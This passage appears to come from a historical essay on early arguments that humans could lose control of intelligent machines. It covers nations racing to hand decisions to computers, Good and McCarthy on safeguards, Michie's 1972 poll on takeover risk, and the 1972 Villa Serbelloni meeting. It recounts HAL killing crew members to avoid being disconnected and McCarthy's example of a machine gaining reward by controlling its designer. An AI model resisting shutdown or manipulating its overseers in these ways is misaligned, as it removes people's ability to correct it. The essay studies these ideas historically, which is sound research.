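2. A nation that has paid for such a machine will want to use it fully, including for major decisions of national policy.
3. If the nation limits the machine's information, the decisions will be worse. If it sets no limits, it has in effect surrendered control to the machine.
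4. A nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would quickly dominate the world.
5. Other nations must therefore hand control to "mechanical ministers" of their own or be dominated by nations that have done so.

The expected result is "a single supreme central authority" over the whole earth.

It is uncertain who first made this argument. *AI Risk & Opportunity* credits "Cade (1966)", but its reference list has no entry under that name. MacGowan and Ordway's *Intelligence in the universe* (1966) also discussed thinking machines. Clarke quoted its claim that a general-purpose digital computer can think "in every sense of the word", but the lines he quoted do not mention rivalry between nations, so they do not show whether Cade was first.

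In this argument, a takeover happens without any machine rebelling, and every government acts for a reason its citizens could understand. The illustrative scores below show how this could happen. Each score is the value of an outcome to one nation, and higher is better.

| This nation's choice | Rival keeps control | Rival hands over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps control | 2 | 0 |
| Hands over decisions | 3 | 1 |

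Whatever the rival does, this nation scores one point more by handing its decisions to a machine. If the rival reasons the same way, both nations score 1, although both would have scored 2 by keeping control. A treaty could raise both scores to 2, provided each nation could check whether the other was complying.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A brilliant leader may still lack oil, soldiers or allies, and the passage gives no evidence that better decisions alone would bring world domination. But if governments believe the premise, they might race to build the machine even if the premise is false.

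D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, also from 1966, tells a version of this story in which the United States and the Soviet Union compete to build superintelligent computers. The American machine, Colossus, prints an unprompted message, "FLASH THERE IS ANOTHER MECHANISM," after detecting Guardian, its Soviet counterpart. One of the two eventually improves itself enough to take control of the planet.

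The Daily Signal's *Dark Side of All-Powerful AI Predicted in 1966 Science Fiction Novel* describes Colossus as designed to be an "unstoppable, unbreakable force" against foreign threats. Defence may give a nation a reason both to build such a machine and to make it hard to turn off, since an enemy could also use any switch that the machine's owners could easily reach.

Good was more hopeful about rivalry. He had wanted a single machine under the United Nations because he feared that several machines might come into conflict, and in 1970 he mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" based on computerised cooperation between countries. He thought the American and Russian machines would decide to merge. The 1966 passage also predicts a single central authority, but a dictatorial one. McCarthy gave a small reason to doubt that machines would choose to merge, writing in 1971 that computers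 have less reason to cooperate than people do, since any computer can run any other's programs.

### McCarthy's memorandum

McCarthy thought people could keep control of intelligent machines even if their countries were in conflict. In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a memorandum for a meeting on AI research and its government funding, particularly by ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, he predicted that machines would eventually do any intellectual task people can do, faster and more reliably. He thought people could stop them from getting out of hand "if people want to do so", because nobody would gain from producing an uncontrollable one.

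If McCarthy is right, both scores in the bottom row of the table should be lower. A nation that hands its decisions to a machine it cannot control puts the machine in charge, so it has not beaten its rival. If both scores fall to 0, handing over decisions never brings a gain.

This is a good reason to think nobody would build an uncontrollable machine on purpose, but a weaker reason to think nobody would risk building one. If the rival is holding back and a machine has a one in ten chance of proving uncontrollable, an outcome scored at 0, building it is worth 2.7 on average (nine tenths of 3), compared with 2 for holding back. A government that scored loss of control as a catastrophe, at −20, would average only 0.7 from building and would hold back. McCarthy's argument works much better if governments both recognise the danger and fear it far more than they fear their rivals.

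He also wrote that the main danger was that "the bad guys" in some conflict would use AI successfully. Each side in a conflict tends to see the other as the bad guys, so this fear could push both to build the machine sooner.

The assumption that people would want to keep control is also questionable. Clarke's article quotes Minsky wondering whether people could keep some control of intellectually superior machines, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke called that phrase ominous and complained that few studies of computers and society had faced the issue. A government in the position described in the 1966 argument might want to keep control but still decide that the consequences of doing so would be too serious.

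### Where McCarthy and Good disagreed

McCarthy did not mention Good in the memorandum. Both men could be right about incentives, because in Good's scenario people build a machine that they expect to control, then gradually lose control by following advice that looks sensible. Their views on what a machine would want were also fairly close. McCarthy thought that the motives of intelligent beings could differ widely, which is a reason to watch them, as Good recommended.

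They disagreed most clearly about timing. McCarthy wrote that little "can or should be done about this now", since any technology for keeping AI under control should be based on a better understanding of intelligence. He thought this understanding was a long way off, and compared the difficulty to that of using DNA to produce an artificial animal that has chosen properties and breeds true. In 1971 he had said that the field might be as primitive as the space program before Newton, and that people should plan no further ahead than the time their technology takes to double, because everyone ignores the plans made for them a hundred years earlier.

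Good recommended considering the machine's repercussions at once, even if there was only a small chance of having it soon, because he thought they would be "so enormous, good or bad".

This dispute rests on a disagreement about how people would build the machine. McCarthy was confident that AI was possible because he thought intelligence was a mechanism that people could understand and then put on a computer. If people must understand intelligence before they can build it, they can use that understanding to prepare safeguards in time. But Good expected people to train a large neural network instead, and then they could have the machine before they understood it. The leading AI systems are trained neural networks, which counts against McCarthy's advice to wait.

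Good said he raised the subject mainly to get the implications and safeguards discussed, and he proposed an association to do this. McCarthy's objection applies to part of the association's work, because its members could hardly have learned to inspect a machine's motivation before anyone knew how the machine would work. But they could have decided in 1970, without a theory of intelligence, who should appoint the operators and whether the machine should have any say in the appointments.

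## How the belief reached the public and later researchers

Nobody seems to have started the association that Good asked for in 1970, but by then anyone who read American magazines could have come across the argument several times. Researchers' warnings reached the public within a few years, usually with something left out or added. They reached the next generation of researchers much more slowly, and some of them may have worked out the argument for themselves.

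### Newspapers, magazines and a film

Wiener nearly reached a large audience in 1949, when an editor at *The New York Times* asked him to describe the coming machine age. According to Pessimists Archive, the editor turned down his first two drafts, then asked for another copy of the first to combine with the second. Wiener said this would take too much coordination, and the piece never ran. The second draft ended by telling readers they could "be humble and live a good life with the aid of the machines" or be arrogant and die.

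Wiener's lecture of December 1959 made headlines, and reporters presented him as a new and better educated Samuel Butler. The comparison was obvious, since Wiener had begun with Butler's prediction.

Samuel's reply gave journalists an expert who argued the other side, and *Fortune* relied on him heavily in October 1964. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) divided the public's fears into three. One was mass unemployment, which he dismissed. Another was that computers would become intelligent enough to reduce people to an inferior role. The third was that people would hand over important decisions to machines that would decide neatly but badly.

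Samuel told Burck that machines would one day program other machines and even design more powerful ones, but only after people had shown them how. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

Burck also repeated other people's estimate that a copy of the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents for each brain cell and 1 cent for each connection. But according to his article, the brain has 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each. At those prices, a copy would cost about $10.5 billion, so the printed figure was nearly 100 million times too high. The corrected figure is far closer than *Fortune*'s to Good's 1962 guess that the whole project would cost between about $50 million and $5 billion.

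The fear about decisions came from an article in *Science* by David L. Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist. They thought computers helped people escape responsibility, and that military systems would react too fast for the people nominally in charge. Wiener had also argued both points. Burck answered that competition would protect businesses, because smarter rivals would easily beat a company that left its judgment to a machine.

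The argument about rival nations, made two years later, was also based on competition but had the opposite conclusion. Both arguments can be right, because people competing with others are at a disadvantage if they delegate to a machine that decides worse than they do, or refuse to delegate to one that decides better. Burck's reassurance therefore holds only while machines have worse judgment than people, and he conceded that a computer with more brainpower than people would also have better judgment.

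Clarke made fun of *Fortune* in *The Mind of the Machine*, which Playboy published in December 1968. He quoted Burck's forecast that the computer would "doubtless" go down in history for economic growth and not for unemployment, and suspected that historians of the late 21st century, "human and otherwise", would find the word "doubtless" funny. He also brought Good's argument to a mass readership. He explained that a computer generation might soon last only a few months, so the merely intelligent machine would quickly give way to the ultraintelligent one. He quoted Good's line about the last invention but left out the condition that the machine be docile.

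Clarke told his readers that people would stop running the world, but he gave them little reason to mind. He himself expected the machines to occupy the deep sea or orbit, while perhaps a million people lived alongside them, much as the Amish live alongside other Americans, with "no areas of conflict".

The film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, kills members of the crew after learning that they may disconnect it, came out the same year. The Guardian's obituary *Irving John "Jack" Good* confirms that the director, Stanley Kubrick, called on Good while making the film. Virginia Tech, where Good later taught, supposes that HAL owed much to him but gives no example of his advice. Minsky also advised Kubrick, but recalled in a Web of Stories interview that he knew little about HAL and that Kubrick would not tell him the plot. According to the IEEE Computer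 Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, Clarke used Good's and Minsky's names to explain how HAL could think. This is evidence that researchers made HAL's intelligence sound credible, but not that either man suggested its revolt.

### What *Life* printed about Minsky

In October 1967, *Life* ran a long feature on whether a machine could learn to think, which Graham-Cumming (2026) has rescanned in *The eerie interface of man and machine (Life Magazine, October 1967)*. The magazine's next big article on the subject, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), was far more alarming. It described a robot at the Stanford Research Institute and attributed almost the entire case for loss of control to Minsky.

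Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would educate itself to genius level within months, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". In Darrach's account, when Minsky was asked why people could not unplug it, he answered that switching off a system that ran the economy would be like cutting off the country's food, and that the Russians were only about three years behind. He also said that if computers ever got control, people would survive "at their sufferance", perhaps as pets.

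This summarizes the argument well, combining Good's intelligence explosion, Butler's concern about dependence on machines and the rivalry between nations, but Minsky probably didn't say much of it in those words. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collected the evidence. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal soon after the article appeared, and in an interview published in 1997 he said the forecast was "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, complained that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach described hurrying down a corridor after the robot at about four miles an hour, but Raphael said that his team had been changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and had never demonstrated anything.

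Darrach made other errors that are easy to check. He got the name of the robot, Shakey, wrong and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that a suitably equipped Shakey could work alone on the moon for months, although the robot could barely get along a straight corridor.

Some evidence supports Darrach. Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan recalls that a former associate warned him about Minsky's taste for outrageous remarks. Minsky may also have misremembered his earlier views in his own favor. In the 1997 interview he said that in 1970 he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that view before 1981.

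Still, a generation is much longer than eight years, and nobody should cite the forecast as Minsky's. It is unclear whether he specifically denied the line about pets. He objected to Darrach's quotations generally, but Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anybody had a copy of the rebuttal. The general worry about control does sound like Minsky, since he had raised it in print in 1966. The quotations still circulate. *This week in The History of AI*, a feature on AIWS.net, repeats the forecast and the line about pets as fact, and misnames the robot "Shakey the Dog".

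### Why the subject went quiet

Muehlhauser traced many of the old predictions about AI to their original sources, which support roughly half of the usual story. In that story, early AI researchers promised human-level machines within about twenty years, failed to deliver them, and lost their funding, after which nobody took such machines seriously.

The optimism was real, and he thinks it peaked between 1956 and 1973. Good and Minsky gave dates, and Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Simon told *Fortune* in 1964 that he stood by this. Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

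But people exaggerate how widespread and how extreme the optimism was. In his best-known sentence, from 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving, and in serving customers face to face. The great majority of early AI publications gave no date for human-level machines. The optimists also did not always convince their listeners. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to talk John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Laboratories, out of his doubts about computers. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted", and when Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, he asked whether he would live that long.

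Governments did cut funding as well. The American government cancelled its support for machine translation after a critical report in 1966. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to stop supporting AI research at every university except two. DARPA, formerly ARPA, reduced its spending around the same time. Yet Nils Nilsson, another leader of the Shakey project, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" for AI. Governments and companies were paying for expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. One of these, which configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

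Researchers probably said so little about superintelligent machines in the early 1980s because they had learned how hard the problem was and were embarrassed by the old forecasts. A lack of money cannot explain their reticence. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers, in the middle of the boom, urged their colleagues not to raise expectations too high. Two years earlier, Patrick Winston of MIT had complained that the field was being "whipsawed by our history". Researchers who wanted to sound sober about expert systems had reason to avoid mentioning Good, who had predicted in a 1970 paper that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years.

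The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. This is an undercount because it leaves out Solomonoff (1985), who forecast in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* that self-improving AI would arrive some time between 1991 and 2045. Muehlhauser also warns that the collection is lopsided, since 46 of its 65 forecasts come from three groups of people and its compilers mostly looked in places they knew.

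### Transmission and independent rediscovery

Researchers who took the argument up again may have got it from the early writers or thought of it themselves. The first case is transmission, where a person believes something because she got it from someone who already believed it, whether directly, through a book, or through a film by somebody who had read the book. The second is independent rediscovery, where she reaches the same conclusion by her own reasoning without having met it before.

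The number of believers is stronger evidence for an argument if they reached their conclusions independently. Suppose a careful person accepts a sound argument nine times in ten and an unsound one five times in ten. Someone who starts out thinking an argument is equally likely to be sound or unsound should raise the probability that it is sound to about 64 per cent on learning that one such person accepts it, and to about 85 per cent if three accept it independently. If the second and third are only repeating the first, the probability stays at about 64 per cent. Agreement from people who heard the argument from others still counts for something if they checked it themselves.

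Even true rediscovery is weaker evidence than it appears from these numbers, because people with the same education and reading tend to make the same mistakes. People who think of an argument and reject it also rarely publish their rejection. One reader of *AI Risk & Opportunity* complained that Muehlhauser's timeline was "cherry picked" for this reason. Muehlhauser replied by asking who had criticised these ideas before 1993. Samuel had done so in 1960. The reader was still right that a list of people who proposed new ideas cannot show how many others dismissed them.

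### Who read Good

Some of the belief's spread is easy to trace. Good had worked under Turing on German naval codes from May 1941, and the two were colleagues again at Manchester after the war, so their agreement hardly counts as two separate discoveries. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz's *The Ignorance Explosion* repeated the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper with "may" added: the survival of man "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". The popular science magazine *Omni* interviewed Good about such machines in January 1979.

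Good's 1970 paper received much less attention, and apparently nobody cited it for its discussion of ultraintelligent machines until 2012. Good mentioned both the dangers and the proposed association in the abstract, but few people interested in AI would have looked in a journal of environmental studies.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a version of the essay with the slow-thinking masters, quoted Good's 1965 passage at length, including the condition about docility. He then complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences", because such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. Vinge evidently did not know that Good had pursued them 23 years earlier. Vinge's prisoner escapes much as Good's machine does, by giving helpful advice, so this part of the argument looks like a real rediscovery.

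It is harder to tell where Vinge got the rest. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he had "discovered" Good's paper, and that people who think about technical progress mostly reach the idea independently. He traced his own version to "Bookworm, Run!", a story about increasing intelligence that he sold to the magazine *Analog* in 1966. That was before Clarke's essay, *2001* and the *Life* article appeared, so he cannot have taken the idea from them. But *Analog*'s editor was Campbell, who in 1932 had written about machines designing better machines, and a young science fiction writer could easily have absorbed the idea from the genre without remembering the source.

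Vinge first called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a "singularity" in 1982, at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University. He told Wired (2012) that Minsky took part. Vinge also met Moravec there for the first time. In a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalled that Moravec "already knew all this" and objected only to the word, since he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to understand what was going on. That two people reached the same view before they met is probably the best evidence for rediscovery in this period. The evidence is not conclusive, because Moravec had spent the 1970s at McCarthy's laboratory in Stanford, where people already hoped to build fully intelligent machines.

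Vinge first used the word "singularity" in print in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, four years after the interview with Good. Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* documents this with a scan of the page.

### The revival

From the 1990s, people mainly picked up the argument from one another rather than reaching it independently. The extropians, a group of enthusiasts for using technology to overcome human limits, started a mailing list in 1991. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, it hosted hundreds of discussions whose ideas later appeared in the published work of Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early messages private, so it is hard to establish who persuaded whom. Muehlhauser describes the futurists of that decade as a fairly tight-knit group who used the same few lists or regularly talked to people who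 did. Eighteen of them published forecasts that advanced AI was coming, but these amount to far fewer than eighteen independent opinions.

Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, thirty years after Good proposed his association. Good had left open how much ability a machine gains by using its intelligence to build better machines, and Yudkowsky made this question the key issue. Bostrom was writing about superintelligence by 1998, and his book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014.

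Barrat's 2013 book reintroduced Good to general readers. In the extract on Gizmodo, Barrat says Good considered the intelligence explosion "inescapable and beneficial", and ends the famous quotation just before the words about docility, as Clarke had done in 1968.

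## How many AI researchers agreed in the 1960s and 1970s

Most AI researchers published neither warnings nor rebuttals, so someone had to ask them what they thought. Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh University, surveyed researchers in 1972. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, knew of no other survey about human-level AI from the next three decades.

### The poll of 1972

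Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence, and reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article in *Nature* (Michie, 1973). One question concerned the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

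About half of the researchers who answered thought the risk was more than negligible, although only a handful of people in the field had said anything like that in print.

Michie described these answers without giving counts and did not say how many people skipped the question. If all 67 people he polled answered it, about 33 saw a substantial or overwhelming risk. If only 40 answered, the number falls to about 20, or 30 per cent of those polled.

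A table in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) appears to contain the same data as Michie's poll, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. The table looks like a second poll with similar results, and Grace thinks a later collection of AI forecasts accidentally counted the poll twice.

Michie also asked how many years it would take to build a computing system as intelligent as an adult human. Almost nobody expected one in less than 20 years. AI Impacts reads his graph as showing a rough three-way split between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Grace reports a median answer of 50 years among 63 respondents; four people presumably skipped this question. There were apparently only five options, so someone who expected 35 years may have chosen 50.

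These researchers were more cautious than the field's reputation suggests. Grace wrote in January 2015 that almost three quarters of the forecasts had not yet been proved wrong, so almost three quarters of the respondents must have chosen 50 years or more. Good's latest forecast, an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, would have put him in the optimistic quarter.

The median forecast was 2022. It is debatable whether the AI systems of 2026 have adult human intelligence, but that forecast was much closer than Good's.

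About half of the respondents saw a serious risk of takeover, and almost three quarters expected human-level machines to take at least 50 years. Michie did not publish how many people held both views, but if the same people answered both questions, at least about a quarter must have. Those people accepted much of Good's argument but had little reason to act on it in 1972.

### What the poll leaves unknown

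Michie did not explain how he chose the 67. He had been Good's best friend at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre. If he mostly polled people he knew, they had probably heard more about ultraintelligent machines than the average computer scientist had.

The answers are also hard to translate into probabilities. One person might call a 5 per cent chance of takeover substantial, while another might reserve the word for 40 per cent. Michie reported nothing between "negligible" and "substantial", so anyone who thought the risk was small but real may have had to pick one of those. The word "ultimate" also doesn't specify a period, and it is easier to accept that there is a risk over a thousand years than within a career.

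A respondent who expected a takeover did not necessarily dread it. Most respondents thought that machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. Michie wrote that nobody yet had an objective basis for such predictions, and that he could only record samples of subjective opinion.

Even with these problems, the poll is much better evidence than a list of quotations, because it includes people who didn't want to write about the subject. But it covers only one year, and nobody took a similar poll in the 1960s, so any figure for that decade is a guess.

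### Ten men at Villa Serbelloni

AI Impacts could not tell whether Michie had run the poll himself. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found the answer in archives in New York and London. Michie had first tried the questions at a small meeting on the social implications of machine intelligence research, which the Rockefeller Foundation hosted at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, Italy, from 11 to 15 June 1972.

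Ten men took part:

- From universities: Michie, McCarthy, Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, and John Alan Robinson of Syracuse.
- From companies: Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox, Peter Will of IBM, and Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric.
- As "lay assessor": Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject.

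Powell mistakenly places McCarthy at MIT. McCarthy wrote to Michie about the meeting on Stanford University letterhead in April 1972, and that October the SIGART Newsletter (1972), the bulletin of a professional group for AI researchers, also placed him at Stanford.

Michie gave the participants Good's 1965 paper to read, along with an article by Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who objected to relying on computer experts to protect the public from computers. Michie did not include Wiener's 1960 article. Since the participants had Good's paper, their worries do not count as an independent discovery of his argument.

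Each participant received two copies of the questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last, presumably so Michie could see whether the discussion had changed anyone's mind. Participants were to give dates on a scale from five to fifty years, and to say whether human intellectual and cultural life would atrophy, improve or stay the same, and whether there was a significant risk of "an ultimate 'take-over'". Powell quotes the questions but not the group's answers.

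Green's unpublished outline of the discussion lists the dangers the group identified. People might lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because they could not understand complex systems. Networks that ran cities by themselves might disregard human values. Political megalomaniacs might use machine intelligence, as might democratic governments that wanted to watch, persuade and coerce their citizens. The group also feared "international cut-throat competition" to develop machine intelligence.

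The first three dangers are forms of loss of control, but none requires a machine more intelligent than people. Michie explained the danger about cities in his *Nature* article. Ordinary computing would gradually link the systems that ran telephones, sewage, traffic, police and banking, and the linked systems might later become able to plan and make decisions. City dwellers could come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. This is closer to Butler's point about dependence and Wiener's about understanding than to Good's intelligence explosion.

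The group proposed that governments could guard against megalomaniacs by monitoring and restricting access to large databases. For systems that nobody understood, Michie suggested auditing computer programs and doing research on programs that could understand other programs. Such programs would require more AI research, and they would help only if people could understand and trust them.

At the end, the participants signed a joint conclusion. They acknowledged that computer science and automation were having "increasingly important social consequences", but said that machine intelligence needed more time before it was "developed to any significant degree". They recommended no action.

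### Whether they really thought it was too early

Powell argues that the participants were disingenuous when they said 1972 was too early, since they had just spent several days speculating in detail. She thinks they put the matter off because they were worried about their funding and had faith that AI research would help solve the problems it caused.

The evidence about funding mostly concerns Michie. Lighthill submitted his report on British AI research in 1972, and Michie knew before the meeting that the report would threaten his funding. In April 1971, while planning the meeting, Michie described only threats, such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's opinion of their own minds. He intended to call the meeting "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher". By June 1972 the title referred to social implications instead, and Green's outline listed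 about as many benefits as risks. The benefits included computer aids for artists and composers.

Fear for his funding plausibly explains why Michie added the benefits, but it is a much worse explanation of the decision to wait. Michie had a great deal to lose from Lighthill's report, so if this fear made people cautious, he should have been among the most cautious. Yet he published the takeover poll in *Nature* while the report was awaiting publication. He then asked for £4,000 to study the social implications of his field for two years, and in 1974, 1975 and 1976 he tried to arrange another meeting. Balfour warned him that the other participants had shown "rather little support" for a longer study.

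Powell's point about faith in the research has better support, at least in McCarthy's case. McCarthy's letter to Michie lists eleven points he planned to make. He thought people could probably write programs more intelligent than humans in every way, and that it might take five hundred years or only five. He expected that once a machine equalled a person, the next generation of computer would make it much more intelligent. He thought machines were unlikely to want freedom or power, because somebody would have to work hard to give them such motives.

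McCarthy made one exception, for a system that improved itself in ways people did not understand, which he said might be dangerous without precautions. He wrote that a machine trained to make its designer press a reward button might do this more easily "by controlling him than by catering to his whims."

McCarthy's example supplies what was missing from Turing's account of how the schoolmaster would lose control of his two keys. The machine wants the key pressed, and the schoolmaster's freedom to withhold it is an obstacle, even if the machine does not hate him or want power for its own sake. McCarthy thought efforts of this kind at the time were too primitive to be dangerous.

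He concluded that policy on human-level AI could wait until people knew more about it, and he suspected that the participants might "just waste each other's time". He also suggested that one of the first questions to ask an intelligent system would be what policies people should adopt for its use. This suggestion has the same weakness as Good's plan to have the machine explain how to control it.

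The letter reads as a sincere opinion. McCarthy gave reasons for it, and he took much the same position a year later in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*. Powell also quotes him as saying that it was "too early to speculate", but her source is a page in a 2016 book by Margaret Boden, a historian of AI. That page says he refused to attend, and Powell shows that he did attend. In the letter he speculated freely but wanted to postpone making policy.

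That advice is risky by his own dates, because if human-level machines might be only five years away, people who wait until they understand the machines may have very little time left to decide anything. It is more reasonable for somebody who expected to wait fifty years, as the typical respondent in Michie's poll did. Such a person could list dangers in June and sincerely think it too early to act on them.

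Powell's criticism is strongest on the city networks. Michie expected ordinary computing to produce the backbone of such systems "anyway", so people could decide who should audit them without waiting for a theory of intelligence.

### Minsky, Simon and the dissenters

Minsky went further than McCarthy in a 1966 passage that Clarke quoted in Playboy. Minsky thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop", or that people would always be able to compete with them. He found it hard to say how close machines were to that threshold, but he thought that once they crossed it, the presence of intellectually superior beings would change human activities and aspirations "utterly", whether or not people could keep "some sort of control".

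Minsky expressed doubt about control there, but he did not predict that people would lose it, say that the result would be bad or propose any safeguards. Of the four claims that make up the belief, he accepted the first, left the second open and took no position on the other two. People who count him as an early believer in a machine takeover are probably relying on the quotations in *Life*, many of which he may never have said.

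Herbert Simon was more confident than Minsky about dates, but the forecasts of his that Muehlhauser traced concern what machines would be able to do and which jobs people would keep. Simon had some interest in how computers would affect society, since he and Minsky both contributed to a 1964 book on the subject. Counting him on either side would still be a guess, because his forecasts alone do not show whether he expected people to stay in control.

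| Researcher | Would machines surpass people? | Would people lose control? |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Probably, before 2000 | Possibly, so people should plan safeguards |
| Minsky | Yes, at an uncertain date | Left open |
| McCarthy | Probably, in 5 to 500 years | Not if people took precautions |
| Simon | In most kinds of work, by about 1980 | Not addressed in his forecasts |
| Samuel | Only after people had shown them how | No |

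Samuel's refutation of Wiener is the clearest published dissent by an AI researcher on control. Other critics instead rejected the claim that machines would become superintelligent. According to a 1974 article in IEEE Spectrum, one of them compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and believes he has solved part of the problem of getting to the moon. A critic with this view had no reason to discuss whether superintelligent machines would obey, so silence about control doesn't indicate agreement or disagreement.

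Clarke also quoted Selfridge's remark that only a "rabid fringe" believed computers were actually thinking. Selfridge was talking about the computers of the 1960s, so Good and Minsky could have agreed with him, even though the remark sounds like dissent.

### What silence meant

The October 1972 issue of the SIGART Newsletter gives a fair idea of what most AI researchers talked about. Its editor, Stephen Coles, introduced a report on computer chess with Good's opinion that an ultraintelligent machine would follow within five years of a program that could beat the world champion. He then turned to chess ratings, about 1500 for the best program and 2824 for Bobby Fischer, without mocking the forecast or discussing what such a machine might do.

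The same issue reviews the first year of the group's chapter near San Francisco. It describes eleven monthly meetings on subjects including Samuel's checkers program, computer music, robot vision and how to prove that a program is correct. None of the listed talks was about keeping control of intelligent machines, even though McCarthy sat on the panel at the first meeting.

Coles also co-wrote the 1973 paper by Firschein and colleagues, which reported their own study of 41 AI experts. They described the study again the next year in IEEE Spectrum. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see a summary of everybody's answers and can then revise their own. The experts judged when various products would exist and what effects they would have. They expected prototypes of a robot tutor by the early 1980s and of a typewriter that took dictation by the middle of that decade.

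The four researchers worried that such products might displace workers, concentrate decisions in fewer hands, or leave people completely dependent on them for economic forecasts. They also warned that a strong, fast and unpredictable robot could injure a child. They suggested a review board like those in medicine, which could recommend laws and set safety standards. Four years earlier, Good had asked for an association to consider safeguards. The board would have been a practical start, although the researchers were thinking of robots that move around homes, offices and city streets.

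The article reports no result on whether machines might take over human affairs. This is weak evidence of what the 41 experts believed, because they were answering questions about typewriters and tutors and had no reason to mention a takeover. The study already took about five hours of each expert's time, and some answered half-heartedly.

Michie directly asked members of the same profession, at almost the same date, about the risk of takeover, and about half of those who answered called it substantial or overwhelming. An AI researcher who never wrote about the danger had therefore not necessarily rejected it. Most of those who called the risk negligible did not write about it either. Samuel had published his reasons for rejecting the idea, but few others seem to have thought it worth refuting.

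## Why so many early proponents were researchers

Most of the people who suggested before 1970 that humans could lose control of machines were not AI researchers. One not yet discussed is the science fiction writer Jack Williamson. *AI Risk & Opportunity* summarises his novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines ordered to guard people from harm interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists.

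| Occupation | People, with the date of an early statement |
|---|---|
| Writers, mainly of fiction | Butler (1863), Eliot (1879), Forster (1909), Čapek (1920), Wright (1929), Campbell (1932), Williamson (1947), Dick (1953), Jones (1966), Clarke (1968) |
| AI researchers | Turing (1951), Good (1959), Minsky (1966) |
| Near the field | Wiener (1960) |
| Others | Johnson and Kobler (by 1964), Cade (1966) |

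Only three of these 17 people were AI researchers, and one of them, Minsky, left the question of control open. Researchers are prominent only among the seven who were not mainly writers. Three of those seven were researchers, or four if Wiener is counted. Samuel, who published the clearest denial, was also an AI researcher. Researchers are prominent there partly because intelligent machines were their subject, so they wrote much of the non-fiction on both sides.

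The impression also depends on who compiled the list. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, including its cross-references, names eleven people who wrote by 1970, seven of whom wrote fiction. It leaves out Wiener but includes von Neumann, who gave no warning. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of concern about AI and human survival, mentions *Frankenstein*, Asimov and Butler before Turing's 1950 paper. It quotes Turing's admission that he had no very convincing arguments for his views, but those views were about whether machines could think, and he wrote almost nothing in that paper about controlling them.

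Computational Philosophy Lab's *Bletchley Park, Alan Turing and the Age of AI* describes an exhibition that features Turing, Michie and Good. Writers on AI safety also have a reason to prefer these names, since a warning sounds more authoritative from Turing than from a playwright. The first histories of AI had the opposite bias. Powell points out that insiders wrote them to celebrate the field's pioneers and treated criticism as an intrusion. Anyone who relied on those histories would have thought researchers were less worried than they were.

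### Believing that machines could think

People who think an intelligent machine is impossible have no reason to worry about controlling one. If AI researchers were much more likely than other scientists to think such a machine possible, they would also be more likely to worry, even if they were no more pessimistic by temperament.

Suppose that 80 per cent of AI researchers and 10 per cent of other scientists think machines could surpass people, and that half of the believers in each group expect trouble controlling them. Then 40 per cent of the researchers are worried, compared with 5 per cent of the other scientists. The researchers are eight times as likely to worry, even though they have no special knowledge about control.

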